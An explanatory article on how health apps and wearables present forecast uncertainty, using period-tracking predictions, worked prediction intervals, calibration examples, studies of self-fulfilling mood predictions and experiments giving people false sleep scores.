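# Communicating uncertainty in health AI: how forecasts are presented to users and what the presentation does

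## What a health forecast tells its user, and what it can leave out

Health apps, wearable devices and chatbots make forecasts and judgements about their users' bodies. A period app predicts the day bleeding will start, a glucose monitor projects the direction of blood sugar, a watch scores last night's sleep, and a chatbot answers a question about a rash. Some of these systems use machine learning, and some use little more than an average. All of them are sometimes wrong, and someone has to decide how much of that uncertainty to show users.

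Many products give only a *point prediction*, a single value or date with no sign of how far off it may be. Critics of commercial period apps object to this form in particular. A *prescriptive output*, such as "you are not fertile today", goes further by telling users what is true of their body or what to do, leaving them nothing to weigh. Designers and researchers have instead proposed ranges, probabilities, records of past errors, displays that users interpret for themselves, and *hedging*, which means saying in words that an answer may be wrong. Whether any of these serves users better than a plain answer is an empirical question.

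### The menstrual cycle

Several of the designs that researchers have examined concern periods and fertility. A menstrual cycle runs from the first day of bleeding to the day before the next bleed begins. Partway through the cycle, an ovary releases an egg, which is called ovulation. Sperm survive for about five days, and an unfertilised egg dies within 10 to 24 hours, according to *Light Microscopy and Proteomic Patterns of Ovulation in Cervical Mucus*. Sex can therefore lead to pregnancy on about six days of each cycle, the five days before ovulation and the day of ovulation. These days are called the *fertile window*.

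Most menstrual cycles don't follow the textbook pattern of 28 days with ovulation on day 14. In *Real-world menstrual cycle characteristics of more than 600,000 menstrual cycles*, Bull, Rowland and colleagues (2019) analysed records from the contraceptive app Natural Cycles, whose maker employed some of them. The mean cycle length was 29.3 days, and only 13% of cycles lasted exactly 28. Most of the variation in length came from the days before ovulation.

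### Where the uncertainty comes from

Part of the uncertainty in a health forecast comes from the body itself. Wilcox, Dunson and Baird (2000), in *The timing of the "fertile window" in the menstrual cycle*, used hormones in daily urine samples to date ovulation in 696 cycles, and found that it occurred as early as day 8 and as late as day 60. On every day between days 6 and 21, a woman had at least a 10% chance of being in her fertile window, and the chance peaked at only 54%, on days 12 and 13. Even women who called their cycles regular had a 1–6% chance of being fertile on the day they expected their next period. Glucose also varies within one person, who can eat the same meal on two days and reach different peaks. *Interpreting Continuous Glucose Monitoring Through Metabolic Physiology* lists sleep, stress, physical activity and earlier meals among the possible reasons.

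Sensors add noise. Body temperature rises after ovulation by only 0.2–0.3 °C, and a fever, poor sleep or alcohol can distort a change that small. Hormone tests are more precise but not exact. *Level of Agreement Between a Modified, Three-Step Menstrual Cycle Tracking Method* cites earlier research in which ovulation came 24 hours after the surge in luteinising hormone (the hormone that triggers it) in 51% of cycles and 48 hours after it in 43%.

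On some days, users record nothing. Natural Cycles' algorithm found no ovulation in 48% of Bull and colleagues' initial 1.4 million cycles, and three quarters of those cycles had usable temperatures on fewer than half their days. *Within-person modeling of postprandial glucose using multimodal wearable data* began with 485 meals and had complete data for 267. Forgetting to record a period is worse than forgetting a temperature, because two cycles then appear as one long one. *SkipTrack* (Duttweiler, Asokan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a recorded cycle of 55 days. The user probably missed an entry if her other cycles lasted 28, 30, 29 and 32 days, but it is much harder to tell if they lasted 24, 30, 46 and 28. In the paper's simulations, methods that first classified which entries were missing, and then treated that classification as certain, were more prone to bias and overconfidence.

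A forecast may also rest on data from people unlike the user. Li, Gibson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Menstrual cycle length variation by demographic characteristics* that clinical norms for cycle length come mainly from studies of white women. In their data from 12,608 users of tracking apps in the United States, Asian participants had cycles 1.6 days longer on average than white participants, after adjustment for age, weight and other factors. A forecast may assume regular cycles, too. In *The Centers and Margins of Modeling Humans in Well-being Technologies*, Zhu, Sanches and colleagues (2025) examined the period app Clue and found a notice suggesting that people whose cycles vary might want to turn off its predictions. They cite a large US dataset in which 22% of people had irregular cycles.

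Users can sometimes catch an error themselves, but only where they have another way to check. Knowles, Smith and colleagues make this point about sensors in *Attending to the Problem of Uncertainty in Current and Future Health Wearables*. A walker can count steps, but nobody can feel whether a figure for heart strain is right. For mood, a wristband can measure how well the skin conducts electricity, but only the wearer can confirm that she is anxious. No later event shows whether the reading was right, as the arrival of a period does for a period forecast. Knowles and colleagues also describe how users may not know whether a reading is normal, exceptional or worrying, even when the measurement is perfect.

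### A worked forecast

Suppose a woman's last six cycles lasted 26, 29, 31, 27, 33 and 28 days. The simplest forecast for the next one is their mean, 174 ÷ 6 = 29 days. The six cycles differ from it by −3, 0, 2, −2, 4 and −1 days. The squares of these differences add up to 34. Dividing by five (one less than the number of cycles, because the mean came from the same data) gives 6.8. The square root of that, about 2.6 days, is the standard deviation, which measures how much her cycles typically differ from their mean.

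A *prediction interval* is a range that should contain the true outcome with a stated probability, such as 80%. Nau (2014), in *Review of basic statistics and the simplest forecasting model*, sets out the usual formula, though he uses the looser name "confidence interval":

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here s is the standard deviation and n the number of past cycles. The 1 under the root stands for the variation from one cycle to the next, and the 1/n for the error in estimating her mean from only six of them. The multiplier t comes from a standard statistical table. It grows with the probability wanted and shrinks as data accumulate; for 80% and six cycles it is 1.476. So:

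29 ± 1.476 × 2.61 × √(1 + 1/6) = 29 ± 4.2

The interval runs from about 25 to 33 days.

The formula assumes that each cycle is an independent draw from a single, unchanging bell curve, which is only roughly true. Cycle lengths shift with age, and their distribution has a long right tail because a cycle can run weeks longer than usual but not weeks shorter. Nau notes that the calculation also ignores the risk that the model is wrong. Chatfield (1998) warns in *Prediction Intervals* that such intervals tend to be too narrow, because forecasts often do worse on new data than their fit to the old data would suggest. A cruder check doesn't need the bell curve. If the next cycle is no different in kind from the last six, it has a one in seven chance of being the longest of the seven and a one in seven chance of being the shortest. The probability that it falls between 26 and 33 days is therefore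 5/7, or 71%, which roughly agrees with the first answer.

Her standard deviation of 2.6 days is the average that Bull and colleagues found for individual users. Li and colleagues found larger standard deviations, 4 to 6 days in most groups. Bull and colleagues included only cycles with a detected ovulation and excluded users who reported polycystic ovary syndrome or menopausal symptoms, which probably explains part of the difference. With 4.8 days, Li and colleagues' figure for white participants, the same formula gives 29 ± 7.7 days, or 21 to 37 days.

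A single forgotten entry distorts the forecast even more. If the woman fails to log the period between her 31-day and 27-day cycles, the app receives cycle lengths of 26, 29, 58, 33 and 28 days. The mean rises to almost 35 days, the standard deviation rises to 13, and the 80% interval widens to 13 to 57 days. A user who saw only a date would see it move by six days without knowing why.

### Calibration

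Forecasts are *calibrated* when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. If an app gives 100 users a 70% chance of their period starting this week, it should start for about 70 of them. If it starts for only 50, the app is overconfident. Anyone with enough records of forecasts and outcomes can check this.

A well-calibrated 80% interval misses one time in five, or two or three times in a year of menstrual cycles, so one miss does not show that the interval is badly calibrated. A single user has too few cycles to test the claim well. A company with thousands of users can test it, but an average over all of them may hide large differences between groups. For example, an app might issue 1,000 intervals at 80%, with 780 going to people with regular cycles and 220 to people with irregular ones. If 670 of the first group and 130 of the second turn out right, the overall rate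 is exactly 80%, but the rate is 86% for regular users and 59% for irregular users. Even a calibrated interval may not be useful. If an app gave every woman the same interval, wide enough to cover 80% of all cycles in the population, it would be calibrated, but each woman would learn almost nothing about herself.

### Five ways to show the same forecast

If the woman's last period began on 1 March, a 29-day cycle puts the next one on 30 March, and the interval of 25 to 33 days puts it between 26 March and 3 April. An app could show her this in any of the following ways.

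| Form | What appears on the screen |
|---|---|
| Single date | "Next period: 30 March" |
| Range | "Between 26 March and 3 April (about an 80% chance)" |
| Probability for each day | 30 March 13%; 29 and 31 March 12% each; 28 March and 1 April 10% each; 27 March and 2 April 7% each; 26 March and 3 April 5% each |
| Record of past misses | "Compared with our last five predictions, your period came 3 days late, 3 days late, 2 days early, 5 days late and 1 day early" |
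| Open display | A band of colour that deepens towards the end of March and fades in early April, with no dates or figures, beside a space for notes |

The daily percentages, which come from the same curve as the interval, show that 30 March is the most likely day but that predicting this date alone would be wrong about seven times in eight. A woman who has seen only the date will think on 2 April that she is three days late, and may buy a pregnancy test. If she has seen the range, she can tell that nothing unusual has happened yet. But a date is easy to remember, and for many purposes an error of a few days matters little. The app could also give a prescriptive output, such as "carry supplies from 26 March". This is sensible because she gets the benefit of the range without having to read it.

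Users can also misread ranges, because people often take uncertain information as definite. Knowles and colleagues give the example of hurricane maps, where readers mistake the cone of possible storm tracks for the area of strong wind. A user might similarly read a range of 26 March to 3 April as the days on which she will bleed, or treat the first and last dates as hard limits.

Showing a probability for each day lets the user set her own threshold, though it fills the screen with numbers. At a 5% chance, she may pack supplies but not cancel a swim. The probabilities can also change as time passes. If no bleeding has begun by the morning of 1 April, the earlier days drop out and the chance for that day rises from 10% to 33%. The model in *A generative, predictive model for menstrual cycle lengths* (2021) updates its forecasts this way and also accounts for the possibility that the user had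 her period but didn't log it.

The record of past errors requires no probability theory. It compares each cycle's actual length with a prediction, which is the mean length of the earlier cycles rounded to whole days. These are observed errors, so they show how accurate the model has been whether it is good or bad. But five errors are a small sample, and the user has to work out for herself what they imply for April.

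The open display, which shows a colour that can be read in more than one way, is the least useful for booking a holiday, but it lets a user interpret the colour alongside her cramps, her mood and her own sense of timing. Designers call this deliberate openness *ambiguity*. *Modes of Uncertainty in HCI* (Soden, Devendorf and colleagues, 2022), a survey of research on human-computer interaction, finds that the field most often treats uncertainty as something to tame, while another strand of work treats it as a resource.

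### What counts as an improvement

Researchers who compare such displays measure different outcomes. The most basic is understanding, or whether users can correctly say what the display means. *Trust* is a user's belief that a system or its provider is dependable, and a user can trust one without trusting the other. A record of missed predictions may lower a woman's trust in the next predicted date but raise her trust in the company that published the record.

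*Appropriate reliance* means following a system when it is right and setting it aside when it is wrong. It describes behaviour, and more trust does not automatically produce it. Suppose a system gives 100 readings, 80 right and 20 wrong. A user who follows every reading acts correctly 80 times. If an uncertainty display leads her to set aside 18 of the wrong readings and 12 of the right ones, she acts correctly 86 times. If the display makes her more doubtful and she sets aside 22 of the right readings, the total drops to 76, which is worse than following every reading, even though she still catches 18 of the 20 errors. This count treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they rarely are in health. Studies of decisions therefore also assess whether the user chose well given what was at stake.

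Evidence on how information about uncertainty affects trust is mixed. Knowles and colleagues cite experiments in which it raised trust and improved decisions. They also cite work in which a clearer view of how a system operates reduced trust when its outputs were very uncertain. Lower trust is the correct response for a user with a poor forecast, though a company may count it as a failure. Uncertain information also takes slow, effortful thought to understand. Numbers can be hard to decipher, and different people take the same words to mean different things.

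Users' emotions also affect how they respond to a forecast. The same accurate range may calm a woman who feared that her period was late and frustrate one who is trying to conceive and wants to know which days matter. An alert about a possible medical crisis frightens the person who receives it, which makes probabilities harder to weigh. Knowles and colleagues add that if the device errs on the side of caution, repeated false alarms may lead its owner to ignore a real one.

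Designers of open displays care most about two further outcomes, *sense-making* and *reflection*. Sense-making is connecting data with what one feels and knows to work out what is going on. Reflection is looking back on one's experience or behaviour and reconsidering it. A woman who notices that her long cycles follow months of night shifts has done both, but a test of whether she guessed the right date would not measure either. Both also take time and attention, so they suit someone wondering about her sleep over the past year better than someone who needs to eat because her blood sugar is falling.

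## Period apps that present predictions as facts

Nearly all general-purpose period apps show a single predicted date for the next period, and most also show one for ovulation, according to researchers at the University of Otago in New Zealand. A user soon learns whether the period date was right, but she needs an ovulation test to check the ovulation date.

### Nine apps and one invented user

Tylstedt, Normark and Eklund (2023), in *Reimagining the cycle*, examined how period apps portray the menstrual cycle. In October 2022 they searched Google's app store for "menstrual tracking" and took the top nine results, among them Flo, Clue and an app with more than 100 million downloads. They invented a user, a healthy 25-year-old who took no hormonal contraceptives, and entered the same data for her in every app to compare the results. They deliberately made her the kind of user the developers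 seem to have in mind, so the audit tested the apps on an easy case. Each researcher used three apps for two fictional cycles, from registration to quitting, and kept a diary.

Most of the apps placed ovulation on day 14 or 15, although none used body temperature or any similar measurement. The notifications gave no margin of error and had what the researchers called "the tone of a medical authority". All but one app showed fertile days by default. The apps invited users to log a long list of symptoms and moods, most of the moods negative, but did little with the entries beyond adding a dot or an icon to the calendar. One researcher noted in her diary that Clue displayed a message about "getting smarter" whenever she logged something, without showing her what had changed.

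### The day of ovulation

Tylstedt and colleagues compared the apps' dates with the 696 cycles that Wilcox, Dunson and Baird had studied. Among women with 28-day cycles, only 10% ovulated on day 14, and the day ranged from 10 to 22. Other datasets give a higher share. Worsfold, Marriott and colleagues (2021), in *Period tracker applications*, cite records from more than 75,000 users of a home ovulation test, in which 20% of women with 28-day cycles ovulated on day 14 and 27% on day 15, the most common day. Day 15 would be an app's best guess for all of these women, but it would be wrong for nearly three in four of them. It is a poor guess for longer cycles, since Bull and colleagues found that ovulation fell on day 19.5 on average in cycles of 31 to 35 days.

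An app can do better by counting back from the next period. Clue places ovulation 13 days before the predicted start of bleeding, according to its *How are my predictions and averages calculated?* For the woman whose next period is due on 30 March, that gives 17 March. But her 80% range for the period ran from 26 March to 3 April, and counting back from those dates gives a range of 13 to 21 March for ovulation. Even this range assumes that the gap is always 13 days, whereas in the 28-day cycles with ovulation between days 10 and 22, it ranged from 7 to 19 days. An ovulation forecast therefore combines the error in the period forecast with the error from assuming a fixed gap.

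Worsfold and colleagues tested ten apps. They built five profiles from real ovulation-test records, entered six cycles for each and compared the apps' predictions with the expected dates. All ten apps correctly predicted the next period for a woman whose cycles always lasted 28 days. Predictions were usually a day or two early for three women with slightly varying cycles, and two to eight days late for a woman with irregular cycles. The apps were less accurate about ovulation. Nine of them predicted a date for it, giving 36 predictions for the four more regular women. Three were exactly right, nine were a day early and 24 were two to nine days early. Two of the four researchers worked for SPD Development Company, whose ovulation-test data they used, so their employer had a stake in the conclusion that apps need more than dates. Still, the errors are large, and a woman given too early a date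 may think she has already ovulated and have unprotected sex just when she is most likely to conceive.

*What if it's wrong?* (Hohmann-Marriott and Starling, 2022) reports interviews with 25 women in New Zealand who used period apps and were not trying to conceive. The women liked having ovulation predictions, but they didn't know how the apps made them and suspected that the predictions could be wrong if cycles varied. Yet those who used no other contraception expected the predictions to help them avoid pregnancy, and they did not think of this as contraception. A warning that an app is not a method of birth control may therefore mean little to them. The interviewees found the risk of pregnancy more acceptable if they had no strong wish to avoid it, which is reasonable, but a woman can't judge how large the risk is from a date alone.

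The interviews can't show how common this is. *A survey of women's experiences of using period tracker applications* (Broad, Biswakarma and Harper, 2022) found that 11% of 330 users, most of them British, avoided sex on the days their app marked as fertile. Some of those who did may have used other contraception as well.

### The proposal to embrace uncertainty

Tylstedt and colleagues offer designers four suggestions. One is to "support lived temporalities" with displays that follow the body's own time. Most calendars fit the period around work and travel, whereas Clue draws the cycle as a complete circle, whatever its length. Another is to "empower the self" by letting users define their own categories, record the context of a symptom (such as a bad night before a headache), mark unusual days and add their own predictions. A third is to "design less", because long lists of things to log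 take users' time and give them little in return.

The remaining suggestion from Tylstedt and colleagues, "embrace uncertainty", is that designers should show uncertainty and let users explore predictions "for what they are, estimates". They argue that a user can check a period date but not an ovulation date, so a confident tone may give her a false sense of reliability. They concede that a forecast that allowed for the body's variation might tell a user her period will come within the next two weeks, which is probably true but hard to act on, and that users value predictions highly and often judge an app by how accurate they are. They cite an earlier recommendation by Fox and Epstein to present bleeding and ovulation as probabilities, and note that people seem to accept a percentage chance of rain from a weather app.

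Their two-week example probably overstates the drawback. For the woman with six fairly regular cycles, the 80% range covered only nine days, which is narrow enough to plan around. The comparison with weather forecasts is weaker than it seems, because people see the weather every day and can learn how much to rely on a 30% chance of rain, whereas a woman has too few cycles to learn the same about her app. Tylstedt and colleagues did not build such a display or test one with users, so "embrace uncertainty" is still a design proposal, with no evidence yet that it helps.

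### How a prediction can feed itself

Many apps also predict moods and symptoms, which only the user can confirm, and the forecast may influence her judgement. In *It became a self-fulfilling prophecy*, Zhou, Karaturhan and colleagues (2026) investigated this by interviewing 14 women aged 25 to 34, for an average of 24 minutes each. The four researchers then used period apps themselves for eight weeks and kept journals, a method called group autoethnography. One had regular cycles and had used Flo for seven years. Another had polycystic ovary syndrome (PCOS), a hormonal disorder that can make periods irregular. The third was past menopause and on hormone treatment, and the fourth was in perimenopause, the transition to menopause.

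Their accounts suggest a loop that begins when the user logs how she feels. The Flo user was anxious and meant to record "anxiety", but the app had predicted "obsessive thoughts" and offered that as an entry. She chose it because it was close enough and sounded more neutral. The researcher with PCOS noticed that she was matching her mood to the facial expressions on the icons and ignoring the words beneath them. Both women also tended to log only the moods they attributed to their cycles.

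Selective logging alone can make an app look accurate, even if its predictions have no effect on how anyone feels. Suppose a woman has headaches on 6 days of a 30-day cycle, scattered at random, and her app predicts headaches for the 5 days before her period. By chance, about one of the six will fall in those 5 days. If she logs only the headaches she blames on her cycle, she may record that one and leave out the rest. Her history would then show headaches only before her period, which may lead the app to predict them again.

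Zhou and colleagues could not observe this step because the companies keep their models secret, and they had to judge for themselves which features involved AI. But Clue says it uses past tracking to predict when premenstrual symptoms will occur, so the feedback loop is possible in that app, at least.

Finally, users read the new predictions before they feel what is predicted. Three of the four researchers later experienced something an app had predicted. The Flo user had headaches, sometimes immediately after opening the app, and began to wonder whether it knew her body better than she did. The researcher in perimenopause had cramps about an hour after the app predicted them, and thought it had drawn her attention to a sensation she would otherwise have missed. The researcher with PCOS read one morning that she would have plenty of energy, and she did. She took the prediction as a helpful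 nudge.

Interviewees described similar experiences. One compared the app to a horoscope and said that seeing she was ovulating could "psyche me out", because she then expected two weeks of getting steadily worse. Another had felt the same pressure when she tracked her cycle with pen and paper, and avoided the apps' mood predictions for that reason. Her case suggests that a woman's own expectations can have this effect without an algorithm. A participant in *Flowing data*, a study of users' views on privacy, stopped tracking symptoms because her mood and pain seemed to change with the predictions.

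Each of these episodes has several possible explanations. The forecast may have been right, especially if the woman's cycles were very regular. It may have made her notice a real sensation, or caused one. Coincidence is also possible, and Zhou and colleagues do not report how many predicted symptoms never came. The Flo user tried to work out which explanation was right and couldn't.

A researcher in the audit by Tylstedt and colleagues described a "phantom-period" in her diary. She was logging invented data and was not on her period, but she began to feel worried and irritable as she scrolled through the symptoms. An accurate forecast cannot explain her reaction, but it is still one person's impression. To establish cause, researchers have to give people false readings and compare the effects, as experiments with sleep and emotion scores have done.

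The study by Zhou and colleagues has other limitations. The participants were volunteers living in Nordic countries or Germany. The researchers had found the main themes in the interviews before they began their own journals, and they acknowledge that this could have biased what they noticed. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the same women would have felt differently with a vaguer forecast or with none.

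### Self-doubt, reassurance and reflection

A wrong mood prediction could make a user doubt either the app or herself. Only two of the 14 interviewees expressed doubt about the prediction. Another interviewee felt low on a day when her app showed that she was about to ovulate and should be feeling good, and she wondered whether she was entering a depressive phase. She also changed the dates of past periods until the predictions fitted her mood, telling herself that some of the bleeding might have been spotting.

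If a user moves the recorded start of one period three days later, two regular cycles of 29 days become cycles of 32 and 26, and the app will treat her as less regular than she is. But apps give users few other ways to object to a forecast. Clue's *Can I manually change my predictions?* says that users can't, and suggests excluding an unusual past cycle if the forecasts seem badly wrong.

Zhou and Tang (2026), in *Her cycle, its logic*, interviewed 15 app users in China and found that women there also blamed their bodies for failed period predictions. This response appeared in 12 of the interviews, and one woman assumed that "there's a problem with my body". The proportion is weak evidence about users in general, because the researchers had looked for participants with relevant reflections on how the apps discipline women or on privacy and trust. In the survey by Broad and colleagues, some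 respondents were frustrated with their own irregularity when a period came early, but many others were unbothered. One, who used an ordinary app, treated its forecasts as "predictions not facts", which is the attitude that critics want designers to encourage.

Several of the women whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed also understood that irregular cycles or patchy logging would make predictions worse. One used several apps at once and averaged their dates. Comparing the dates also gave her a range, which showed how far the apps disagreed. This method fails when the apps share an error, as in the test by Worsfold and colleagues, where almost every ovulation date the apps gave for women with regular cycles was too early.

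Four interviewees also valued the predictions as confirmation that a bad mood was understandable. One of them checked her place in the cycle whenever she felt terrible, and learning that her period was near made her self-loathing seem less strange. A vaguer display might weaken this benefit. But Tylstedt and colleagues point out that a woman who puts every bad feeling down to her cycle may overlook an illness that needs treatment or a situation that she needs to change. It is unclear from the interviews whether the benefit or the harm is more common. Users' overall view of the apps is favourable. When Broad and colleagues asked users how a period tracker made them feel, 53% chose "prepared" and 49% "in control", while 5% chose "frustrated". The respondents had chosen to use such an app, which probably makes the figures more favourable.

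A confident but wrong prediction could still prompt reflection. The woman who altered her dates said that mismatches made her thoughtful. If her cycle didn't explain her mood, she wondered whether the cause was the weather, bad food or a third hangover in a row. But she also missed the feeling of being confirmed on those days. Zhou and colleagues see a design opportunity in this reflection, because the apps currently do nothing to help users follow it up.

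### When the period is always "late"

A period is late only in relation to an expected date. If an app called a period late whenever it started after the single most likely day, it would do so in about 43% of cycles even for the woman with six fairly regular cycles. People with irregular cycles can be labelled late all the time.

The researcher with PCOS had set both Clue and Stardust to their modes for irregular periods. Both still showed her period as late, at one point by more than a month, and she felt they treated her body as faulty. Sometimes Stardust displayed "This is cycle day 92" instead. She liked this plain count, which did not measure her against a normal cycle, and began using Stardust much more. Once her period was over 30 days late, Stardust stopped showing it as late. She found this more inclusive, but nothing on the screen explained the change, and she was left "confused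 and empty".

The researcher in perimenopause had no period during the eight weeks, but Clue's perimenopause mode kept predicting one "just around the corner", so she reasonably came to trust its predictions less. The researcher past menopause had no use for a period forecast because her hormone treatment fixed the dates of her bleeding. She hoped to learn how her moods related to her hormones, but Balance, an app for menopause, gave her no predictions and no analysis of what she logged, and logging became a chore.

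These are three women's experiences, but other studies report similar ones. The scoping review *Motivations for Use, User Experience and Quality of Reproductive Health Mobile Applications* covers several studies which found that users were upset when predictions didn't match their cycles, especially if those cycles were irregular. One 21-year-old told Broad and colleagues that it was disheartening to see "60 days late" when doctors were already overlooking her condition. Another respondent said that her data had helped her get a PCOS diagnosis. An app could keep a log without showing a forecast, since the log can be valuable even to someone for whom the forecast is useless.

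### What Flo and Clue disclosed in 2026

By mid-2026 the companies openly admitted some of this uncertainty. Flo states on its website that nobody can predict ovulation with 100% accuracy. When its algorithm can't predict a user's cycle length well, because her cycles are irregular or she rarely logs them, the app widens her fertile window to about 14 days, in effect showing her a range. A user who doesn't know the reason could easily conclude that she is fertile for two weeks, when the true window is still about six days within or near that period. The same page advertises that 90% of users said Flo accurately predicts the start of their period. That figure measures users' opinions, not the share of predictions that came true.

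Clue is even more candid in *What's the fertile window?*, which says that the estimate in its ordinary tracking mode has never been tested in a research study and came from scientific literature that did not account for variation between cycles. The app still shows the estimate, including in perimenopause mode, unless the user hides it. Clue's *How do I know when I'm ovulating?* describes the ovulation date as "only an estimate" and recommends ovulation tests. Yet Clue's *My current tracker knows my cycle already* tells people switching from another app that three past cycles are enough to calculate period dates, the fertile window and ovulation day "with accuracy".

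Much of this hedging appears in help pages and disclaimers, away from the forecast, and few users may see it. One woman interviewed by Zhou and colleagues said that nobody reads thirty pages of terms and conditions, and others said they had never looked for an explanation of how the predictions worked. Zhou and colleagues also found that Flo's logging screen did not indicate that the suggested symptoms were predictions. Google puts the hedge closer to the forecast by calling the fertile window and ovulation day in its health app "estimated", but the word does not show how large the error could be.

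The companies' advice on wrong forecasts may also encourage users to blame themselves. In *Why aren't my cycle predictions accurate?*, Clue lists stress, sleep, diet, jet lag and medication among the causes, and asks users to track more consistently. This advice is sound, but the list doesn't mention that cycles also vary for no visible reason, so a woman who has done everything right will still get wrong dates.

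### Untested remedies

Zhou and colleagues propose several changes, none of which they tested. The simplest is to have users log how they feel before they see any prediction. The app would list symptoms in the same order every time, without suggestions, and would let users write freely or create their own labels. The idea draws on "cognitive forcing", a technique from research on AI-assisted decisions that slows people down so that they use the AI's output more deliberately. Logging first would have stopped Flo from turning "anxiety" into "obsessive thoughts", though a user might still remember yesterday's forecast. The company could also measure the accuracy of its predictions more fairly, because the forecast could no longer directly influence that day's entry.

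They also imagine an app whose predictions gradually fade in and out, so that users don't come to depend on them. If the app chose the gaps at random, a woman could compare her headaches in weeks with and without predictions, which the Flo user could not do. Fading would suit mood predictions better than period dates, because some users need to know when to pack supplies.

The third remedy Zhou and colleagues propose is explanation. The app would label suggested symptoms as AI predictions that may be wrong and ask users whether a prediction had been accurate. It would reveal the details in stages to avoid overwhelming people. Some interviewees took little interest in explanations, so a short note beside the forecast seems more likely to work than a longer help page. Zhou and colleagues are wary of the word "accurate", though, since a mood prediction that is initially wrong may come true because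 the user read it.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that apps tell people with irregular cycles, perimenopause or menopause that predictions may not work well for them, and let them turn predictions off. Clue already lets users hide its predictions, although the setting also removes their averages. Turning off predictions would spare a woman with PCOS the daily message that she is late, but it would not help the researcher past menopause, who had no predictions and wanted the app to make use of her data. In the long run, Zhou and colleagues want researchers to develop models that do not treat the regular cycle as the norm.

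## Experiments with false sleep and emotion readings

The women who felt what their period apps had predicted could not tell whether the prediction had caused the feeling. Experimenters can test for this kind of effect by randomly assigning people false good or bad readings. The two groups should have slept equally well on average, so a large difference between them afterwards suggests that the reading caused it. Researchers have done this with sleep scores and, in 2026, with a recovery score for runners. Others have changed the label on a real signal from the body to see whether people's emotions change to match the label.

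### Invented figures for last night's sleep

*Placebo Sleep Affects Cognitive Functioning* (Draganich and Erdal, 2014) reports two experiments with students. In the first, 50 undergraduates rated how deeply they had slept. They were then told in a five-minute lesson that adults normally spend 20–25% of their sleep in REM, and that people who get less do worse on tests of learning and memory. The experimenter attached electrodes, let the students watch their own brainwaves, and pretended to calculate last night's REM share on a spreadsheet full of charts. Some students saw 16.2% and others 28.7%.

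The students then took a demanding arithmetic test in which a recording plays a digit every 1.6 seconds and the listener adds each digit to the one before it. Students given the bad figure averaged 22.1 correct answers out of 50, and students given the good figure averaged 34.8. The students' own ratings of their sleep did not predict their scores.

The gap is about twice the standard deviation within each group, which is suspiciously large for the effect of a single false number. The experimenter who gave the test also knew which figure each student had received, and could have influenced the results unintentionally. For the second experiment, with 114 students, Draganich and Erdal therefore had an assistant who didn't know the hypotheses give the tests in a separate room. They also added three tests. The gap on the arithmetic test halved. The last column below gives each gap as *d*, the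 difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation within them, calculated from the published averages.

| Test | Told they slept badly | Told they slept well | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding digits (out of 50) | 26.2 | 32.2 | 0.80 |
| Listing words that begin with F, A and S | 43.9 | 51.0 | 0.59 |
| Matching symbols to numbers | 59.8 | 64.2 | 0.44 |
| Repeating a list of digits (longest list) | 7.1 | 7.3 | 0.19 |

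Only the first two differences were statistically significant. Draganich and Erdal had expected no effect on the digit lists, because real sleep loss rarely affects that task, but the lack of a significant effect on the symbol test surprised them.

It is hard to tell whether the bad readings lowered scores or the good readings raised them. Two other groups of 29 students received no reading, but the paper compares the "good sleepers" and "bad sleepers" with published norms instead of with these students. On the arithmetic test, the "good sleepers" scored below the norm of 36 and the "bad sleepers" much further below it. On the word test, the "bad sleepers" scored at the norm and the "good sleepers" well above it.

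The students may also have been trying to do what the experimenters expected. Draganich and Erdal reject this explanation because, among students who knew the study was about sleep but got no reading, those who said they had slept badly did not do significantly worse. But the correlations between reported sleep and scores on the two tests that mattered were 0.31 and 0.33, and with 29 people a correlation has to reach about 0.37 to be significant. These students also had not been given a lesson predicting that people like them would fail, and a student who had could have given up sooner.

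The experimenter also presented the reading with more authority than most apps have. He or she said that many people had doubted the technique but leading sleep specialists had since found it reliable, and that people's own impressions of their sleep were a poor guide. In both experiments, 88% of the students who got a reading said they had believed it completely.

These findings do not mean that believing one slept well can make up for a short night. The Conversation's *Think positively about sleep by all means*, a critique of the study, points out that real sleep loss also affects stress hormones, glucose metabolism and immunity. Draganich and Erdal measured none of these and did not deprive anyone of sleep.

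### False feedback for people with insomnia

Gavriloff, Sheaves and colleagues (2018), in *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports*, used a setup closer to the way people use a wearable. They gave 63 people with insomnia a wrist device that estimates sleep from movement. At each person's usual rising time, the device displayed a false figure for sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed spent asleep. The figure was good for 31 people and bad for 32. Participants reported their symptoms just before they saw the figure, at noon and 3 p.m., and in the laboratory that evening.

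By evening, the people shown the bad figure felt less alert (*d* = 0.79) and more sleepy and tired (*d* = 0.55) than those shown the good figure. If the scores follow bell curves, a random person from the "good" group would feel more alert than a random person from the "bad" group about 71% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. By noon, mood and alertness had already risen more in the "good" group.

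Performance on a vigilance test differed by only 0.12, and a test of how strongly sleep-related cues caught people's attention also showed no significant difference. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect on vigilance, since the data are compatible with a difference anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6. Still, the contrast suggests that the reading changed how people judged their state more than the state itself. A falsely good score could be a hazard, because someone might feel fit for a long drive without reacting any faster.

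Gavriloff and colleagues had no group without feedback, so they too cannot separate the harm of bad feedback from the benefit of good feedback, and they followed people for just one day. But their main result agrees with an older experiment by Semler and Harvey (2005), *Misperception of Sleep can Adversely Affect Daytime Functioning in Insomnia*. Semler and Harvey also gave people with insomnia false feedback in the morning, telling them they had slept badly on 32 nights and well on 34. Bad feedback led to more sleepiness and negative thoughts during the day, and people watched themselves more closely for signs of poor sleep. Movement sensors showed no difference in actual sleep between the two kinds of night.

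The same influence can help people if the reading is true. People with insomnia often believe they took longer to fall asleep, and slept less, than sensors indicate. According to *Does providing feedback and guidance on sleep perceptions using sleep wearables*, studies find a mismatch between perceived and recorded sleep in 9–50% of them. The British Psychological Society describes earlier research in which people with insomnia became less anxious about sleep when a wrist sensor showed they had overestimated how long they lay awake. A vague reading might have reassured them less.

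### A single bad score that did nothing

A bad score might also worsen the next night's sleep, if the person lies awake worrying about it. Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022), in *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, tested this with 54 adults who described themselves as good sleepers. They kept a sleep diary for a week, supposedly to help develop a scoring algorithm. Each participant then received an email showing either a score of 92 out of 100 with a smiling face or a score of 22 with an unhappy face, and kept the diary for another week.

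The score made no significant difference to how much people's minds raced at bedtime, how anxious they felt or how well they reported sleeping. In the second week, people given the good score reported sleeping 13 minutes longer, and people given the bad score reported sleeping 8 minutes longer.

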